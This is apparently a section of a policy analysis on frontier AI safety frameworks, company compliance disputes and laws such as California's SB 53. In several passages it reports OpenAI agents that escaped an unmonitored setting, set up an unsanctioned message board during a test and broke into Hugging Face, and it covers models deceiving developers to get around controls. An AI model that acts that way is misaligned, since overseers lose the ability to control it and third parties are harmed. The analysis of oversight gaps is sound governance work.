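xAI's case is the simplest. Its August 2025 framework included a numerical limit: the company would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company explained that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts as an agent. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, which was just inside the limit.

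Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for the new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones, which it had not published. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that people had been using a new model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. That is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it, and Google may have done the testing it promised.

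The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, is the most instructive because both sides argued from the same document. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as its first to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity, though it lacked definitive evidence that the model had done so. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links that threshold to several protections, including one against misalignment in a model that the company uses heavily in its own work. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put this protection in place.

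OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it needed the extra protection only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work unsupervised for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own staff. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

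OpenAI's reading may have been what its staff meant when they wrote the framework. But the company had written an unclear promise and then interpreted it in its own favour at launch, and its reading depended on an ability it could not measure well. California's law on safety frameworks had taken effect the month before, so the argument was also about whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

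The same protection came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents had reportedly worked on their own for days, which seems to meet the condition OpenAI had said was missing in February. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

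Critics also argued that the agents had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, at which the company had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not directly answer whether they had. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the agents had crossed the threshold. He admitted that it refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that nobody outside the company knew whether the flaws the agents used were severe enough.

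In August, however, the framework did constrain OpenAI. The company announced that it could not rule out Astra, an unreleased model, reaching the Critical threshold. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stronger security requirements. Altman said the company needed "a little longer to do this safely". Later that month, OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. In September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

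OpenAI thus lost time on a valuable product after applying a threshold it had written down earlier. This is the best case in the record for defenders of written commitments, who expect them to work this way. But the Hugging Face break-in had become public only about two weeks before the pause, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both developments as signs of growing risk, so nobody can tell how much the threshold alone would have slowed the company. OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its models. That may well be true, but a company that revises its top threshold in the same month that a model first reaches it keeps much of the freedom that a minimum is supposed to remove.

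### Loosening by revision

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it beforehand. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

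According to Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also allowed this if any rival had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

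These clauses are defensible, because one company's restraint protects the public less when a dangerous ability is already on sale elsewhere. But they prevent the commitments from guaranteeing a minimum. Suppose two companies both require strong filters against biological weapons questions, and a third releases an equally able model without any. The first two may then weaken their filters without breaking their commitments, so the least careful developer sets the level for all three.

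In February 2026 Anthropic went further and rewrote the policy. The old version had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Williams and Freund list what changed:

- Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause.
- It stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of current abilities and now specifies them for the next level only.
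- It moved protection against theft by a state's hackers from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.
- It dropped a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, along with the promise to show at that point that it had brought the risks down to an acceptable level.
- It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the risk categories, as well as its references to hacking.

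The revision loosened promises about future models but did not lower any protection already in place. Under it, Anthropic now also publishes a risk report every three to six months, keeps a public list of safety goals, and promises a serious effort to match any rival that has more effective safeguards at a similar cost.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models existed by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the company could not build some of the strongest protections without help from the rest of the industry or from national security agencies. It could have kept its old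 promises by defining the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a fourth reason, which Gallagher quotes. The old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold might force a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Still, this is a serious problem for any rule under which a company tests its own models and bears the consequences of a bad result, because stricter consequences give the company more to gain from finding that the threshold has not been reached.

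Reactions depended largely on what people thought the old promise had been. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause alone. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly told him so more than a dozen times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the policy with somewhat stronger safeguards and with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, but complained that Anthropic had changed the requirements when they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later accepted it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They worried that other companies would cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their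 own frameworks without adding the new reports.

Anthropic's argument is a problem for defenders of voluntary commitments. By February 2026 the industry had the Seoul commitments, the EU code and a California law. If these had reliably held its rivals to a minimum, Anthropic would have had less reason to fear that keeping its own promises would leave it behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

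Later events complicate that claim. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It no longer had a written promise to do so. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly called for a slowdown, so Anthropic was less alone than in February. A company can evidently pause without a commitment, or drop one without lowering its current safeguards. A written commitment is one influence among several, and in Anthropic's case probably not the strongest.

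The new goals have some force even though Anthropic calls them non-binding. In February it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October. The company set the goal and judged the result itself, but the goal had a deadline and a benchmark that it could have missed.

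METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more from February 2026 onwards. By August 2026 Anthropic had again updated its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision is sensible when the science is young, and some changes make a policy stricter. But anyone who wants to hold the company to its commitments first has to establish which version was in force at the time.

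### Standards, incentives and evidence

*Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, helps explain this mixed record. It argues that governing frontier AI requires all three. Standards are a detailed, agreed definition of what is safe and secure enough. Incentives are companies' reasons to follow the standards. Brundage would prefer US federal fines, but government purchasing rules, insurance premiums and checks by investors could also work. Evidence is what would convince a sceptical outsider, including a competitor, that a company is following the standards. It can come from published information, third-party assessments and protected whistleblowers.

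A declaration or voluntary commitment supplies only the standard. Under Brundage's definition, the Seoul commitments do not fully supply even that, because each company sets its own thresholds and there is no agreement on what is safe enough. The cases above had different gaps. xAI had a precise standard and a public test score but faced no consequences when it missed the limit. Google may have met its standard, but evidence was missing. The 2023 weight-security promises carried no penalty, and for eleven companies there was no public evidence of compliance.

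Companies usually have an incentive to break their written safety commitments. OpenAI's new monitoring checks a model's output continuously and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and Constantin reports that it takes roughly 20% extra computing power. A shared requirement to run such monitoring would remove the advantage of skipping it only if each company could see that the others were running it. Without that evidence, a careful company has to assume that its competitors may be cheating, and Brundage thinks this suspicion is already leading companies to cut corners.

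The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows that adding a penalty does not fix the other weaknesses of written commitments. California's law gave OpenAI a reason to follow its framework, but OpenAI had written the framework, and no independent body could decide what it meant before the model went on sale. Johnston said the law sets a low floor because it only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and not violate it.

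Brundage's three elements also leave out a company's power to revise its own standard. A company can openly and legally lower that standard and then comply with it. Gallagher treats this as a separate gap in the law, and it is how Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. A shared text like the Seoul commitments is better protected because no single signatory can rewrite it. But the Seoul commitments oblige companies to have thresholds without specifying what they must be, so a signatory can loosen its own framework and remain in good standing.

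### What a visible breach is worth

Defenders can fairly reply that critics can list broken promises only because companies made them. A developer that publishes no commitments never appears in the Midas Project's tracker, though its conduct may be much worse. On this view, the list of breaches is evidence that codification works, because the written commitments turned private corner-cutting into a public embarrassment.

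The reply holds for several of the cases. Nobody would have known that 71.9% was an unacceptable score for Grok Code Fast 1 if xAI had not named a limit of 50%. The Midas Project found the gap in OpenAI's safeguards by comparing the company's framework with its safety report. Anthropic's revision caused an argument because readers could compare the old and new versions. In all three cases, however, people identified the problem using the company's own framework. The international commitments contributed indirectly, by leading more companies to publish one.

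The Hugging Face break-in became visible because the agents attacked another company, not because of a written commitment. Critics could use OpenAI's framework to name what had happened, but it did not help them discover that monitoring was switched off. Sixteen companies made a written promise about weight security, and the public still cannot tell whether eleven of them kept it.

Public scrutiny also has to change what companies do. In February critics said publicly that OpenAI had skipped a protection against misaligned models. The company disputed the meaning of its own wording, kept the model on sale and, five months later, had no monitoring on the more capable model that escaped. Monitoring may not be exactly the protection the critics had in mind, but it is close enough to suggest that embarrassment did not fix the problem, since the fix came after the break-in. After missing its own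 limit, xAI exempted one model and brought a later one in at 49%. That result might reflect a real improvement in honesty or only attention to the test.

If the main penalty for breaking a commitment is embarrassment, a company can avoid it by writing less precise commitments. xAI's numerical limit was one of the clearest commitments in any framework, and xAI's breach of it was the clearest violation. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found commitments so vague that readers often could not tell whether a company had kept them, and a company with such a framework will rarely be caught breaking it.

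Gallagher sees the same incentive in Anthropic's response to the California law. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, shorter document to comply with it and kept its more detailed scaling policy voluntary. Anthropic was not trying to hide information, since its voluntary risk reports disclose far more than the law requires. But it would face penalties only for violating the shorter document, which requires so little that Gallagher expects an auditor would find the company in compliance.

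## Whether the texts created a common vocabulary

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in different senses in its compliance document and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The compliance document must follow California's law, which defines the term as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets that definition aside in a footnote and uses the phrase for dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI also uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European rules, uses the 50-death figure. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars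 of economic damage.

Defenders claim that codification gave governments and companies common terms, so that an official could read two companies' reports and tell which model is more dangerous. This is partly true, since most frontier developers now write about the same subjects under similar headings. But they define the levels of danger differently, so the official would need each company's definitions to compare the models.

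### Shared headings

The nine elements that METR looked for in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* are the nearest thing the industry has to a standard table of contents. In December 2025 the gaps were these:

| Element | Companies without it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Weight security | Naver |
| Safeguards on released models | None |
| Conditions for halting release | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
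| Conditions for halting development | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | None |
| Procedure for updates | None |

The three elements every company has are ones a large software firm would probably have anyway. Most of the gaps are in the parts an official would use to compare dangerous abilities. A low test score from a company that doesn't try to draw out a model's full abilities is weaker evidence that the model isn't dangerous than the same score from a company that does.

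NVIDIA and Cohere depart furthest from the pattern because they organise their frameworks around particular kinds of harm, including harms short of catastrophe. NVIDIA's risk categories depend on a model's abilities, intended use and autonomy, and they include large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside hacking and weapons. Cohere's list includes child sexual exploitation.

xAI and Magic use the common headings but rely more on numerical benchmarks than the others. For biology and chemistry, xAI's limit is that a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal test. This measures how often the model refuses, so a model with expert knowledge of pathogens could pass. OpenAI's biological threshold measures what the model could help someone do. Both companies would report that they had applied a threshold for biological risk.

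The three oldest frameworks already used the headings before the Seoul commitments, so governments did not invent them. The commitments then helped to spread them to companies such as G42 in Abu Dhabi and Naver in South Korea. Companies also borrow from one another. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists its influences, which include the British government's 2023 catalogue of safety practices, METR's work, and documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum.

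### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Most company frameworks cover biological weapons, so comparing how they do so is a fair test of whether the companies mean the same thing by the same terms. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026 and OpenAI's framework of April 2025. OpenAI was still applying that version in September 2026, though it had announced a rewrite.

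| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | None | "Tracked" level: people with low to medium resources get enough help to create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm | None |
| Main level | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: the model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats |
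| Upper level | The model replaces scarce specialists, so that a well-resourced team could develop and use a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | None | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it can make a regulated or new one through connected equipment without human help |
| Help compared with | For the upper level, what people could do with the best AI models of 2023 | A world without generative AI | The tools available in 2021 |
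| Weapons covered | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |

One model could cross some of these thresholds and not others. Suppose a model can guide a chemistry graduate through making a known poison that might kill a few people in one building. OpenAI's High level, read literally, covers this because it requires only that the threat be known. OpenAI could reply that its whole framework concerns severe harm and that it would not count such a case. The model would probably reach Google DeepMind's tracked level at most. Anthropic has no threshold for it because the weapon could not do catastrophic damage.

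The upper levels differ on who receives the help. OpenAI's Critical level depends on whether a model enables an expert to develop a new threat, while Anthropic's depends on whether a team could manage without the expert. A model that enables a leading virologist to design a new pathogen, but is useless to anyone less skilled, could be Critical at OpenAI and fall short of Anthropic's level. A model that runs laboratory equipment by itself to make a known, regulated agent could also meet only OpenAI's level, because Anthropic requires the weapon to be new.

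OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines are more similar than they seem, since the public had little generative AI in 2021. Meta's framework, which METR quotes, differs in a more important way because it counts what Meta's model would "uniquely enable". An ability that a rival's model already offers might therefore not count.

Two companies can also use the same word for different levels. Microsoft and OpenAI both rate models "High" and "Critical". If a model made it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and use a known biological weapon, Microsoft would rate it Critical, while OpenAI would rate it High unless it could also do something worse. An official who compared only the labels of two such models would wrongly conclude that Microsoft's was more dangerous.

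These differences affect only models near the thresholds, which are the ones companies find hard to decide about. Any of the three companies would act on a model that could guide a student through making a pandemic virus, and none would act on one that only repeats a textbook.

The gap is wider for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's scaling policy has no hacking threshold that a model with the same abilities could cross. Anthropic could still protect such a model well, but the policy would not help an official compare it with Astra. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) described an "emerging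 industry consensus on core cyber thresholds", based on discussions among the forum's member companies. Anthropic, a founding member, removed hacking from its policy the same month.

The companies have a better common vocabulary for weight security, taken from an outside source. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to RAND's five levels of protection by number. Google DeepMind recommends an enhanced version of RAND's level 2 for models at its biological threshold. Anthropic says the whole industry would need roughly level 4 for models at its upper biological threshold. However, Google DeepMind adopts only the goals of each level, not the specific measures RAND listed.

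Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposed a similar scale for dangerous abilities before most companies had written their frameworks. Standards bodies such as ISO would break each ability into the smaller skills that a model must acquire first. Company frameworks could then refer to the standard list, and outsiders could check every company against the same steps. Pistillo, who works at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, suggested that the Frontier Model Forum begin by seeking agreement among developers. He also noted that the second draft of the EU code asked companies, where possible, to define their risk tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale". The final code's requirements for tiers, which METR reproduces, do not include a common scale, so each signatory chooses its own tiers.

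### The OECD's questions

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct lists eleven actions for AI developers, such as identifying risks before release, reporting what a model can and cannot do, and investing in security. The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) turned the code into a questionnaire and opened it to all developers in February 2025. The questions fall into seven groups: identifying and evaluating risks, managing them and securing information, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Organisations answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Japanese firms such as NTT and Fujitsu, and some much smaller companies.

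Readers can use the answers to compare procedures, such as which organisations use outside testers, have a plan for incidents or label generated images, and to see whether an organisation changes its account in a later round. They can't use the answers to compare levels of danger, because organisations can properly answer the same question in different terms. When the OECD asks how an organisation classifies risks, a frontier developer can answer with capability thresholds and a telephone company with a list of sensitive uses. The OECD also does not audit the answers.

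This isn't enough to support the defenders' argument, but the questionnaire covers subjects that most company frameworks leave out. Governments chose those subjects, and the companies answered questions about them. The answers' main weakness is that they have no common unit. Standard answer formats for a few of the questions, such as how long outside testers had with a model before release, would make the published reports much more useful with little extra work.

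### How far the terms reach into China

No Chinese company signed the Paris Call, and the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul have not published full frameworks. But the ideas have spread beyond the signatories, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) show in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In July 2025 the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework as an example for other developers. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk that can lead to limits on development or release. It sets thresholds for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. For biology, it recommends tests including LAB-Bench, a public benchmark that Anthropic used on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

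That November, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could use a model to produce complete attack code, which is close to what Western companies call uplift to novices.

Chinese companies have made less specific promises. Seventeen of them, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed commitments in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including for alignment. In July 2025, five more signed an updated version that mentions the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but has not published the results.

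China's official rules use similar terms for different things. Under measures from 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release, showing among other things that the model upholds core socialist values and avoids discrimination. A technical standard from 2025 covers 31 kinds of risk, including content safety, commercial fairness and reliability. A British official and a Chinese one could each ask for a safety assessment before release and receive documents with little in common. Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

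Zhang and colleagues see an "emerging global convergence" on company frameworks, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They are recommending that Chinese regulators require such frameworks, which the regulators have not done. They do show that Chinese experts already describe the worst dangers in much the same way. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding official document, includes both weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Zhang and colleagues' threshold for an AI catastrophe, at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, is consistent with both California's law and the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. These similarities would give the two governments a starting point if they ever negotiated a rule on AI and biological weapons.

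### "Frontier" and "incident"

The companies and governments have not agreed on what "frontier" means. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model can stop being frontier when a better one appears, even though it is as dangerous as before. Legislators wanted a fixed test, so they used the amount of computation in training. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, while the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore falls under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but is not a frontier model in California. OpenAI uses both thresholds in its governance framework and neither in its Preparedness Framework.

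The number of companies that "frontier" might cover has also grown. Pistillo cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks and, according to the company, cost about $5.6 million to train. A definition based on spending or computing power has to be updated to account for such models, and one based on ability depends on thresholds that differ between companies.

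The meaning of "incident" is just as unsettled. The Chinese guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they cover both tampering with models and AI-generated cyberattacks. The EU code sets reporting deadlines according to the harm done. OpenAI's own plan uses definitions "optimized for operational decision-making", and the company then checks each event against the legal criteria to see whether it must be reported. Having two definitions is reasonable, because a company needs a broad internal one to catch problems early, but governments then see only the events that meet the legal test.

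The Hugging Face break-in shows why the definition of an incident matters. Before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone, they had set up an unsanctioned message board inside a test. A definition that requires harm would exclude the message board, but under one that includes early signs of lost control, it was the most useful thing to report, because people could still have stopped the attack. The Paris Call's signatories recognised the value of a common way to classify incidents, but they did not choose between these definitions.

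### What the words leave out

People who share a vocabulary tend to look for the things it names. The dangers listed most often in company frameworks are biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Governments have taken up the same list. In 2024 a US national security memorandum directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test whether models could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. This was an unusual concern for a public agency, but a few AI companies had already written it into their policies.

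Discrimination, privacy and lost jobs have no such thresholds. Meta's framework has one for fraud, but only for automated scams that cause widespread economic damage. In METR's comparison, the companies that discuss discrimination are exceptions. The Chinese standard, which covers 31 kinds of risk, is more relevant to someone refused a loan by a biased system than any of the three frameworks in the table is. Critics can fairly object that the companies' choice of words has made some harms look like the real subject of AI safety and others like a distraction. Testers and money are limited, so this affects which tests exist.

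Defenders reply that any first vocabulary is partial and that people can add to it, as happened with persuasion. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a danger in its first framework but dropped the category in April 2025. Three months later the EU code made harmful manipulation one of four risks that signatories must assess. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for it that September, and OpenAI covers it again in its governance framework, so a public text can evidently restore a subject that a company has dropped. Google DeepMind also extended its framework in April 2026, adding tracked levels for harms that are significant but not severe.

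The new entries, however, are much less developed than the old ones. OpenAI has three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which it thinks is better addressed by monitoring a model after release. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. Monitoring may well be the right approach, since manipulation depends on how people use a model. But it means that the EU code's drafters could add a term to the companies' vocabulary without supplying a way to measure the risk, so an official still cannot compare two companies on it.

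## Whether governments turned voluntary texts into law

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large frontier developer that does not publish a safety framework with capability thresholds. No company had such a framework before September 2023. This is the best case for the ratchet from voluntary practice to law, and we can test it by following the practice from text to text. At first, companies alone decided where to set a threshold, whether a model had crossed it, and whether the safeguards were good enough. A law could take any of these decisions away from them.

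### Sixteen companies in Seoul

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen companies to promise something similar. Each agreed to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

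The two governments had added a deadline and many more companies. Signatories also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to share with trusted outsiders, including their home governments, any details they could not publish. But the companies kept all three decisions. Nobody was assigned to read the frameworks, and home governments would contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate".

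### The European code

In Europe the law came before the voluntary text, the reverse of the order in the ratchet argument. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. The Act already required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties were binding but general, and in July 2025 the code of practice filled in the detail.

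The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, to write the code, rather than company staff. Yoshua Bengio led the group on assessing risks, Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on governance. The researchers Markus Anderljung and Marta Ziosi were vice-chairs. Nearly a thousand people and organisations could comment on the drafts. The AI Office also held separate workshops for the companies that build the models, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access.

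Signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and to "only proceed" with a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. As Zhang and colleagues explain, they must also estimate when they might build a model beyond their highest risk tier, so that authorities can prepare. They have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Signatories must give the AI Office the unredacted framework and, in most cases, let qualified outsiders test the model. The Seoul signatories had not promised any of this in such detail. Each company still writes its own risk tiers and its own criteria for acceptable risk.

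Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the closest to existing safety practice, and objected to the rest, especially the copyright provisions. No leading Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they meet the Act's obligations.

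The Commission could not enforce those obligations until August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and make a company withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine for breaking the Act is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that departs from the code has not automatically broken the Act, but it will have to explain how else it complies. The Commission is therefore the only regulator in this chain that can overrule a company on whether its safeguards are good enough. That power comes from a law that legislators settled before any international commitment on frameworks existed.

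### California after a veto

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate frontier models. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, so the international commitments cannot have given him the idea.

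Newsom then convened a group of AI experts to advise him. In July 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener said he had rebuilt SB 53 around the group's recommendations and its principle of "trust, but verify". The California Legislature's analysis names three advocacy groups and no companies as the source of the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one draft would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give a new auditing industry time to grow. The legislature left the audits out of the final version.

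The clearest evidence that voluntary practice fed into law is the enacted text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), reproduced in the law database AGORA. In their findings, the legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that not all developers were providing reporting that was "consistent and sufficient". Defenders of a legal floor make almost the same argument.

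The law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The main addition to what companies were already doing is the duty to comply. A company that ignores its own framework can now face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

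The legislators also added duties that no company had imposed on itself in this form:

- A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of the catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.
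- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.
- If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The whistleblower rules are unusually strong. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

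The duty to report covers a narrow set of incidents, and most categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a few months after the law took effect, injured no one, so whether it counted as a critical incident would depend on how a lawyer read the deception category.

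A maximum fine of $1 million is small, because the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. One such fine is at most 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue, while the EU's 3% would be at least $15 million. A state that wanted only to deter would have set the fine much higher, but a public finding by the attorney general might hurt a company more than the fine.

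### New York and Illinois

New York's legislators first passed a bill much closer to the one Newsom had vetoed. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court to stop the violation.

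That version also defined incidents more broadly. Developers would have had to report a model that acted on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if this gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, even if nobody was hurt. The OpenAI agents that set up their own message board in July 2026 would probably have met this definition, which legislators had written more than a year earlier.

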